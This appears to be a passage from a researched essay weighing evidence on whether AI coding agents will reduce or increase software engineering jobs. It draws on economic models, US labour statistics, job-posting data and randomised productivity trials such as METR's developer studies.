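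Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. While 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to review code that they hadn't written. The sample came from social media and a paid survey platform, so it doesn't represent developers in general. An engineer may finish earlier and still be worn out. Simon Willison, who reported large gains from AI, has also said that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. If engineers run out of concentration before the end of the working day, the hours that AI frees up are worth less than the hours it replaced.

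Wu and colleagues found that 61% of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Part of the reported saving may therefore come from skipped supervision, whose harm shows only when something goes wrong.

Code review could absorb a large part of the time saved by a coding speedup. If engineers spend 30% of their week coding and begin to code twice as fast, they save 15% of the week. If review took 5% of their time before, as Kumar and colleagues found, it could quadruple before the saving disappeared. But review may start from a higher base. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites an earlier finding that developers spend 6.4 hours a week reviewing code, or 16% of a 40-hour week. In that case review could only roughly double, and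 a team that merged twice as many changes, with the same care for each, would use up the whole saving.

Other duties hardly change with the amount of code anyone writes. On many teams, engineers take turns being on call, staying reachable at night and at weekends to fix faults in live systems. With week-long shifts, each engineer is on call for about nine weeks a year if six people share the rota, and thirteen if four do. AI may help them find faults faster, but the rota still needs enough people who know the system.

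Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that engineers cannot hand over the work of knowing a system, because they can be responsible only for software they understand. Ewerlöf allows that people can skip reading the code for prototypes and for programs that only they will use, which largely removes the bottleneck in those cases. The essay is a practitioner's opinion, but engineers' behaviour with agents fits it. In a dataset of coding-agent sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, developers asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code, 19% of the time against 13%. The developers had volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical.

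Companies also lose knowledge of their systems when engineers leave. In the field study of 78 developers, seniors needed much less time than juniors to work out what a program did, and *Knowledge Activation* attributes this gap to knowledge built up inside the organisation. If a company cuts staff to match its coding gains, the remaining engineers may therefore need longer to understand the systems they inherit.

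### What the remaining work is worth

For more than twenty years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted programmers, who mostly write code, separately from software engineers, who also do the other work of building software. Programming has been shrinking as an occupation and pays much less than software engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that writing code was losing value long before AI.

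The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) explain why automating some tasks could make the remaining human work more valuable. They build on the "O-ring" theory of production, in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of every task, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the others. When a machine takes over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest, and good work on those tasks counts for more.

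Suppose an engineer spends two hours a day each on design, coding and review, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the three qualities multiplied together, or 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If AI does the coding at the same quality, the engineer can spend three hours each on design and review, which raises the value to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. An extra hour of review now adds 6 instead of 4. Engineers who are good at design and review therefore become more valuable to the company, and their pay could rise.

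The number of engineers could still fall. If the company only wants the original output of 8, the engineer can produce it in four hours instead of six, with two hours of design and two of review. The one-third saved is the share of the day that used to go into coding.

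## The case that cheaper software creates more work for engineers

If AI lets an engineer finish six hours of work in four, the engineer keeps a full-time job only if someone wants enough additional software to fill the other two hours. People who expect AI to increase engineering work think companies will want it, because software is expensive and most companies have much less than they could use.

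Proponents often call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal because people would find new uses for cheaper power. But extra steam power still required coal, whereas AI agents might do the extra programming without people. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox creates jobs only if buyers respond strongly to a lower price and the technology is a poor substitute for workers. Demirer and colleagues estimated a low elasticity of substitution, which suggests that AI is still a poor substitute for software engineers. It is much less clear how strongly buyers respond to lower software prices.

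In *We are all Product Engineers now*, the blogger Seldo (2026) argues that the websites of dentists, schools and government departments are bad because the people who need better ones can't afford them at current prices. Many small businesses don't have their own software and get by with a spreadsheet, a group chat and someone's memory. Seldo assumes that there is no upper limit to how much software people need, and admits that this is a bold assumption. Seldo adds that someone who rejects it probably thinks the profession is doomed.

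### Cloth, steel and cars

The best historical evidence for this argument comes from Bessen, who studied three American industries over as much as two centuries. During the nineteenth century, cotton textile workers became nearly 30 times as productive, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. Employment in steel and car making also grew for decades while productivity rose quickly.

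Employment then fell, from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011 at mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 at steelworks. Foreign trade accounts for part of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

Bessen explains the reversal with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people put different values on different uses of the same thing. If stone gets cheaper, existing customers save money, and others begin to use it in place of brick or to pave roads. Likewise, people will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but few will buy curtains until cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, most of its possible uses cost more than they are worth, so a price cut brings in many new ones. Once people have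 clothes, sheets and curtains, a further cut brings in hardly any new uses.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. Bessen estimated it at the start and end of each industry's data.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

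These figures are less solid than they look because they come from a model. Bessen assumed that the values people put on different uses follow a lognormal distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a long upper tail. Under that assumption, elasticity is always above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones, so it must fall from above 1 to below 1 if prices start high and drop far enough. The model's very close fit to the data is weak evidence for it, because two series that both trend for a century are easy to fit. The rise and fall in jobs doesn't depend on the model, though, and other economists have found the same rise and fall across manufacturing.

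The history doesn't show how far along this path software is. Bessen concluded in *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the published version of the work, that today's technologies may cause some industries to decline and others to grow. Cloth also became cheaper slowly, which gave buyers time to discover new uses. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose about 3% a year between 1820 and 1900. At that rate, a 15% saving in labour per unit takes five or six years, and the 90% saving in Dario Amodei's forecast would take almost eighty. If AI delivers either saving much faster, demand might eventually catch up, but engineers could lose their jobs in the meantime.

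### How strongly buyers would have to respond

In Bessen's model, competition keeps the price of a product equal to the cost of the labour in it. If workers become 1% more productive, the price falls by about 1% and the quantity sold rises by ε%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit now takes 1% less labour, so employment changes by ε − 1 per cent. Higher productivity therefore creates jobs if the elasticity is above 1 and destroys them if it is below 1.

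For larger changes it is better to calculate in full. Take the earlier case in which coding is 30% of the work and becomes twice as fast, so that each unit of software needs 0.85 times as much labour as before. If the price also falls to 0.85 of its old level, the quantity bought is 0.85^(−ε) times the old quantity, and employment is

0.85 × 0.85^(−ε) = 0.85^(1−ε)

But the price most customers pay covers sales, support, computing, management and profit as well as engineers' pay. If engineers' pay makes up half of the price and the rest stays the same, a 15% saving in labour lowers the price by only 7.5%, to 0.925 of its original level. Employment is then 0.85 × 0.925^(−ε).

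| Price elasticity | Employment if engineers' pay is the whole price | Employment if it is half the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.07 |

People who cite the Jevons paradox tend to overlook the last column. When engineers' pay is half the price of software, an elasticity of 2, close to Bessen's estimate for cotton in 1810, is slightly below the 2.1 or so needed to keep every engineer employed. For small savings, the break-even elasticity is roughly one divided by engineers' share of the price, so if their pay were a quarter of the price, demand would need an elasticity of about 4.

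Larger savings in engineers' work are harder to offset with higher demand, because the price of software still has to cover other costs. If a piece of software took only 10% of the engineering work it takes now, and engineers' pay had made up half its price, the price would fall to 55% of its current level. With a demand elasticity of 2, only a third of the jobs would remain, and keeping them all would take an elasticity of nearly 4. Elasticities also tend to fall as a product gets cheaper, as they did for cloth, so later price cuts may raise demand less than the first one did.

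The calculation also assumes that companies pass the saving on to customers. A company with few competitors may keep its prices the same and take the saving as profit. It would then need 15% fewer engineers, whatever the elasticity. But AI may also speed up delivery or let a company tailor software to each customer, and either could increase demand without a change in price. Bessen makes the same point about automation in factories.

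Estimates of the elasticity of demand for software are scarce, and people who use the Jevons argument rarely offer one. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) is sympathetic to the argument. It suggests that the question for companies will shift from whether a program is technically feasible to which additional purposes make one worth building. But it leaves open whether demand will grow disproportionately, an empirical question that productivity gains alone can't settle. In one discouraging early sign, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no rise in total use.

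### Software for sale and software for the company's own use

Cloth is also a misleading comparison because every extra yard takes extra labour, while a software publisher can sell another ten thousand subscriptions to an existing program with almost no extra engineering. Lower subscription prices could therefore attract many more customers without creating more work for engineers. A greater variety of software, such as new products, new features and versions for particular customers, does create more work.

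Cheaper development can increase the variety of software that companies produce. Suppose a scheduling program for veterinary practices costs $1 million to build, and each customer brings in $1,000 over the life of the program after other costs. The publisher needs 1,000 customers to break even. If the development cost falls to $850,000, it needs 850, and specialised markets that were slightly too small become worth serving. The increase in engineering work depends on how many such markets there are, which the price elasticity of existing software doesn't measure.

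But most developers don't work for software publishers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, publishers employed 10% of US software developers in 2025. Computer systems design and related services, which includes firms that build software to order, employed 29%, finance and insurance 11%, and manufacturing 8%. Some companies that sell software or online services may be classified under other industries, so 10% probably understates the share of developers who make products for customers. Even so, a large share of all developers must be writing software that their employer or a single client will use.

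Software that a bank or hospital builds for itself has no market price. Managers compare a project's cost with what they expect it to be worth, so the demand added by a lower cost depends on how many projects were worth slightly less than the old cost. A hospital might have ten possible projects that each cost $100,000, six of which are worth more than that. If the cost falls to $85,000 and one of the other four is worth $90,000, the hospital now builds seven. Those seven take as much engineering work as 5.95 projects did before (7 × 0.85), almost the same as the original six. If none of the other four is worth more than $85,000, the hospital still builds six and needs 15% less engineering work.

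Engineers' pay is probably a larger share of the cost for this kind of project than for software on sale, because the hospital doesn't pay for sales staff or advertising. That brings the hospital closer to the middle column of the table, where demand doesn't need to be as elastic. But staff still have to learn each new system and change how they work, however cheap the code is. A hospital that could afford seven projects a year may find that its nurses can adapt to only four.

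A company can also gain work by taking customers from competitors. An insurer that uses AI to offer a better app may win customers from its rivals and hire more engineers, even if people buy no more insurance in total. Raymond and Dillon warn that this kind of gain can make results at individual firms look better than the effect on the whole market. Results at large firms can also look worse than the effect on the whole market, since people they turn away may find technical work at smaller firms. It therefore helps to look at the whole economy to find out whether cheaper software creates jobs overall.

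### The official counts

The US government's most detailed count of developers comes from a survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports the results for May 2025. Two websites that republish the Bureau's data, *Software Developers salary* and *Computer Programmers*, give the figures for a year earlier.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
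|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2.0% |
| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16.1% |
| Both | 1,764,310 | 1,780,120 | +0.9% |

Programmer employment fell steeply and developer employment grew slowly, as one would expect if AI were taking over the writing of code. But programmer employment was already falling before AI, and some of the change may come from employers giving the same people a different title. Changes in title don't affect the combined employment of the two groups, which barely changed.

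The survey is also slow to pick up changes because the Bureau pools six rounds to get enough responses. For May 2025, those rounds go back to November 2022. Most of those responses predate coding agents, so the count gives some evidence about the period of autocomplete and chat but almost none about what has happened since.

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) uses a much higher count, which Slashdot's *The Case Against an Imminent Software Developer Apocalypse* quotes as a record 2.5 million in February 2026. *Why hasn't AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026), from Bessen's institute at Boston University, TPRI, puts the increase since the launch of ChatGPT at more than 400,000 jobs. That implies growth of about 5% a year, compared with 2% in the employer survey.

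Both counts rest on government data, but they differ by about 800,000 people. Self-employed developers, whom the employer survey leaves out, can explain little of the gap, because the Bureau's projections include them and still start from only 1,717,800 developers in 2025. A broader definition of the job in the larger count probably explains more. Neither count supports the view that AI has already caused a large fall in the number of developers.

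Growth in the count doesn't show that cheaper software caused it, either. Demand can grow because the price falls or because people want more software at the same price. The Bureau expects future growth to come mostly from the second cause, as companies need developers for AI products, connected devices, robots and computer security. If demand for developers was already growing 4% a year for such reasons, and the count grew 2%, AI could have left fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been, even though the total rose.

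The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 10% more software developers in 2035 than in 2025, about three times the growth it expects across all occupations. This is less optimistic than its previous projection of 15.8% growth between 2024 and 2034, which it was still using in July 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The previous projection was 1,961,400 developers in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The new one is 1,892,600 in 2035, nearly 70,000 fewer. For programmers, the projected ten-year decline went from 6% in the Bureau's *Computer Programmers* to 7.3% in the new figures, according to the data site Wagedex.

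These projections are weak evidence about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) cautions that the exact numbers hide a lot of uncertainty and that the Bureau adjusts for new technology conservatively, for instance when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. In slides published by the National Academies, the Bureau described its methods as "not designed for extremely rapid structural change". If agents transform programming within a few years, the projections will miss the change, whether it creates jobs or eliminates them.

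### Postings and hires

Job postings respond faster than headcount. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software developers' share of postings also rose in most of the other large economies it studied, though not in Germany or France.

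The rise started from a very low level. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which means they were about 37% below it in February 2025. Postings for all jobs were roughly back to their early 2020 level.

Cheaper software is only one possible reason for the recovery. Indeed found that 37% of the increase in the year to May 2026 came from jobs with AI in the title, many of them presumably at companies building AI products. Those companies may be hiring because investors are funding AI, rather than because cheaper software has attracted new customers. Indeed also found that 71% of the increase came from senior roles, which fits with the falling junior hiring seen elsewhere. It notes that the recovery's correlation with the launch of Claude Code doesn't show that one caused the other.

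More recent figures are weaker. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) covers openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March. The recovery may have ended after the spring, or it may have been strongest outside the technology industry, which Indeed's data cover but Rachitsky's don't.

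More job openings also don't necessarily mean more hiring. In Rachitsky's figures, engineering openings have risen 44% since January 2024 while hiring has fallen 17%. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000, and the number has dropped every year since. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. Companies could also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, and the openings and hiring figures come from different data providers, one covering the world and the other the United States.

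The number of developers can grow while hiring falls if fewer people leave, so record employment doesn't mean a graduate will easily find a first job.

Since the start of 2023, openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have risen 56%, compared with 43% for engineers. This may be a sign that cheaper code also creates work for people who aren't engineers.

### The boom, interest rates and tax

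All of these totals moved for reasons unrelated to AI, and the timing makes the reasons hard to separate.

The hiring boom of 2021 distorts any comparison that starts at its peak. Raymond and Dillon found that at firms that never adopted Copilot during their study, monthly hiring fell by a third, from 2.7% of the workforce in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024, although some staff at those firms may have used other AI products. They estimate that shocks to technical occupations as a whole explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

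*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analyzes 238 million US job postings and finds that postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Those occupations also had a larger fall in postings in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the cause. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, industries that react strongly to the cost of capital, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

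Software projects are sensitive to interest rates because companies pay for them first and benefit later. A project that will bring in $120,000 in three years is worth about $113,000 today at an interest rate of 2% and $98,000 at 7%. If it costs $100,000 to build, it is worth building at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Rising rates can therefore reduce the amount of work for engineers, just as cheaper development is supposed to increase it.

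Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI tools and has an interest in showing that those tools haven't destroyed jobs. The dates still make a good case that AI didn't start the decline, but they don't rule out that AI made it deeper or longer, particularly after agents arrived. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment overall but poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

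A change in US tax law that took effect in 2022 is easier to overlook. Companies could previously deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they paid it, but a provision of the 2017 tax act made them spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen if the work took place abroad. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent it all on developers in the US could deduct only 10% of that spending in the first year, so it would owe tax on $900,000 despite having made no profit. At the 21% corporate rate, the tax would be $189,000, more than the median annual pay of a software developer.

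The burden was worst for young companies that were hiring quickly. It faded over time for companies with steady spending, since they could add up deductions from earlier years. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States but kept the fifteen-year rule for work abroad. Tax changes thus made hiring developers more expensive just as the boom ended, and cheaper again a few months after Claude Code appeared. They can't directly explain why the share of software postings also rose in other countries, but they could have contributed to both the slump and the recovery in the American figures.

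## What controlled studies of programmer productivity show

Higher interest rates, the tax change and the end of the hiring boom affected companies with and without AI tools, so national job totals can't isolate the effect of AI. A randomised trial can isolate part of that effect by letting chance decide who gets a tool, or which tasks people may use it for. Both sides of the comparison then face the same economy and have, on average, the same skills. A company that tests a tool on volunteers loses this protection, because volunteers tend to be people who already expect the tool to help. According to Wix's *Beyond Enthusiasm*, the website builder's five-week test of AI coding tools began with 21 volunteers.

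Trials of programmers estimate the number of tasks one engineer completes in a given period, which is *a* in Raymond and Dillon's identity. Most of these trials tested tools that are now several years old.

### Trials of coding assistants, 2022 to 2024

The best-known experiment took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The server had to read a text request and return the correct text response, and participants were done when their code passed twelve automatic tests. Forty-five of them, chosen at random, could use Copilot. Everyone could search the web, and pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

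Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a 55.8% reduction in time with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. People usually quote this as "55.8% faster", which understates the speedup, because taking 55.8% less time means working about 2.3 times as fast.

The task was about as favourable to an AI tool as possible, because it was small, self-contained, and consisted almost entirely of writing a kind of code that is common on the internet. Most participants lived in India or Pakistan, and their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year, so they were not typical of the engineers whose jobs are in dispute. The comparison also covers only people who finished. A quarter of the participants dropped out, so the two groups of finishers may have differed even though participants were assigned at random. The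 true effect is larger than the estimate if Copilot helped some weaker programmers to finish, and smaller if the people it served badly gave up. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

The number nonetheless became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature covered by *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. According to the review, studies that extended this work to broader populations have all found smaller gains. For instance, an experiment with Copilot at the Australian bank ANZ found a gain of 42% on set programming tasks, according to *Dear Diary* (2024).

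*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test that Google ran on 96 of its full-time engineers in the summer of 2024. Google gave them an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and asked them to turn it into a service that logs messages. They had to search an unfamiliar part of the codebase, write and edit code, update the build files and get the tests to pass. Half could use three AI features: one that completed code, one that adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and one that edited code from a written instruction.

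The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others took 114. After adjusting for experience and working habits, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%. The adjustment mattered because, by chance, 44% of engineers in the AI group normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% in the other group. People who code that much were about a third faster on the task anyway. The difference was statistically significant before the adjustment but not after it, when the confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more.

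Paradis and colleagues note that their estimate agrees with the 26% increase in completed tasks at three other companies. The two figures are close, since 21% less time per task means 27% more tasks an hour, but this is weak confirmation because they measure different things. Google timed one programming task, while the 26% covers everything engineers did in a working week. An engineer who spends half the week on tasks like Google's and finishes them in 21% less time gets about 12% more done overall. Either Google's figure is low, the 26% is high, or the developers with Copilot moved some of their time from other duties to coding. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow any of these explanations.

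### Behind the 26%

The 26% comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, the largest randomised evidence about programmers at work. Cui and colleagues used data from experiments that three companies had run to decide whether to buy Copilot. Microsoft offered it to half of its participants in September 2022 and to the rest the following April, earlier than planned, because they were asking for it. Accenture ran a five-month trial in its Southeast Asian offices in 2023. An unnamed large electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to everyone but randomised the date, so some teams got it six weeks before others. The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

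| Company | Developers analysed | Increase in pull requests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% |

Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero. The combined figure of 26% weights each company by the precision of its estimate, so Microsoft gets almost two-thirds of the weight and the manufacturer gets about 6%, even though it had twice as many developers. The combined figure therefore mostly reflects the result at Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

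The estimates are noisy because developers complete few pull requests. Before the trial, the average participant completed 0.86 a week at Microsoft and 0.13 a week at Accenture, which is about one every two months. A 27% increase at Microsoft therefore amounts to about one more pull request per developer every four weeks, and developers complete none in most weeks.

The figure also describes the effect on developers who used the tool, and many didn't. Two weeks after Microsoft's first email, only 8.5% of the developers it had invited had signed up, and reminders the next February raised this to about 43%. To estimate the effect on users, the researchers divided the difference in output between the invited and uninvited groups by the difference in their use of Copilot. That method is legitimate, but a manager who buys licences gets the average effect across everyone offered the tool, including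 those who don't use it. In the months before the control groups had access, being invited raised completed pull requests by 4.7% across Microsoft and Accenture, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Adoption has risen greatly since, so 4.7% is also a poor guide to the effect today.

In Microsoft's trial, newer and more junior developers seemed to gain more from AI. Pull requests rose 39% for developers with below-median tenure at the company and 13% for the rest, and they rose 40% for junior grades and 7% for senior ones. In Google's trial, senior engineers may have gained more. None of these differences is statistically significant, so they could be due to chance and don't reliably show whether AI will spare junior engineers or replace them.

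Evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a higher share of changes from developers who used Copilot. At Accenture, developers who used Copilot compiled their code almost twice as often, but a smaller share of those attempts succeeded. This may mean they were accepting suggestions and running them to see whether they worked.

### Slower, and sure of being faster

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that did not rely on toy tasks or counts of pull requests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial of 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1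 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI. The developers did the work, submitted it for the project's usual review, made the changes reviewers requested, and reported how long it all took. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with both a chat window and an early agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The trial therefore mainly tested a tool that was part coding assistant and part coding agent.

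Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who saw the study design beforehand predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Screen recordings show some of the reasons. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, and they spent 4% of their time waiting for output and 9% checking or cleaning it up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found support for five of the twenty explanations they considered, including that the AI was unreliable and that much of what a maintainer knows about an old project isn't written down for an AI to read.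 They saw no sign that developers who had used Cursor before did better.

Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. If they had used it only when it saved time, they would have been no slower. The slowdown therefore means that AI made some of the work slower, and that developers either misjudged when it would help or knowingly traded speed for comfort. Some did say that working with AI took less effort.

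The trial also shows that lines of code can be a misleading measure of productivity. Developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they were allowed to use AI, but they took longer to finish their tasks.

Becker and colleagues studied only sixteen developers, all working on projects they knew well. They warn that the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code, where developers have less of an advantage over the AI. They also expected the result to change as models improved.

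### The developers who wouldn't go without

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on 143 codebases. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, and new developers took 4% less. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

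The table converts the main results to the same measure, the change in time per task. A negative number is a speedup.

| Participants and date | Tools | Change in time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, 2022 | Autocomplete | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Three companies, 2022–2023 | Autocomplete | −21% | −32% to −6% |
| Google engineers, 2024 | Coding assistant | −21% | −40% to +3% |
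| Open-source maintainers, early 2025 | Chat and early agents | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The same group, late 2025 (10 people) | Latest tools, including agents | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New open-source developers, late 2025 | Latest tools, including agents | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The people and tasks differ from row to row as much as the tools do, so the table doesn't show how the quality of the tools changed over time. The two rows for the maintainers come closest, and going from 19% slower to 18% faster in about half a year would be a big change, if it is real.

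METR considers its late-2025 figures a weak signal and thinks they probably understate the gain from AI. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take four hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

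AI saved eighteen hours of labour on that tenth task only if the developer would have spent twenty hours on it without AI. If it wasn't worth twenty hours, it would never have been done, and AI has added two hours to the workload. The difference is large for staffing, because a task that AI makes worth doing raises T, the workload, while a task that AI shortens raises a. METR's missing tasks are probably a mixture of the two, and no trial can separate them afterwards.

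METR lists other problems it judged less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long they had spent on the agent's task. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's worry, because if developers can partly tell which tasks AI will speed up, the tasks they withheld were probably among those with the most to gain. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%, far below the multiples that some programmers report.

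### Newer trials of agents

METR has since tried to get around the refusals by letting every participant use AI. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

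That is a big difference between two models in the same year, on one task scored by time. It doesn't measure how much either model adds over working alone. But a company that already pays for agents may find it more useful than such a measurement, since its next decision is usually whether to upgrade.

Programmers who work faster can also end up knowing the code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a modified tic-tac-toe game in up to 50 minutes. Half of them, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would be tested afterward.

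The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Balepur and colleagues then asked all the students twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed, and the agent group did much worse. Finally, all the students added features to their game without the agent. The agent group did only slightly better, although it had started from better code. When the researchers compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

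Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file answered about 78% of the questions correctly, while those who accepted them by typing the next prompt got about 62%. Each subgroup had only a handful of people, and the careful reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz beforehand. Students working on a game for course credit with GPT-4.1, now an old model, also have little in common with engineers who expect to maintain their code for years. But if professionals lose understanding in the same way, a trial that stops timing when the task is finished counts the hours saved and omits the hours someone later spends working out what the code does.

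### What programmers report about themselves

Companies rarely run trials, and many instead ask their engineers how much AI helps, but the trials give reason to be careful with the answers. In the web server experiment, participants who used Copilot estimated on average that it had made them 35% more productive, which was less than the measured gain. Programmers in the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average, so using the tool apparently didn't improve people's estimates of how much it helped. The maintainers in METR's trial expected AI to speed them up and, after months of working with it, believed it had done so by nearly the same amount, when it had actually slowed them down.

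The largest recent set of self-reports comes from a METR survey published in May 2026. Of the 349 technical workers who answered between February and April, 87 were software engineers and most of the others were academics, researchers, founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

METR also asked how much AI increased the value of respondents' work, which can rise less than their speed. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and accurately report an enormous speedup, even if the project hardly needed a dashboard. Median answers to three versions of the value question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that their value multiplier had been 1.3 in March 2025, during the trial in which AI slowed the maintainers down, and expected it to be 2.5 by March 2027.

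One version of the question came close to asking about headcount. It asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. Someone who answers "two" thinks AI does the work of one extra person. Even a correct answer would only determine *a*, because the question is about a fixed amount of work.

There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who know how far off the maintainers' estimates were, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked into the claims of the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. But the survey took place after agents had improved a good deal, and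 METR doesn't consider an average gain of this size implausible. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which suggests the gains aren't entirely illusory, though METR considers this evidence weak too.

### Why none of this measures headcount

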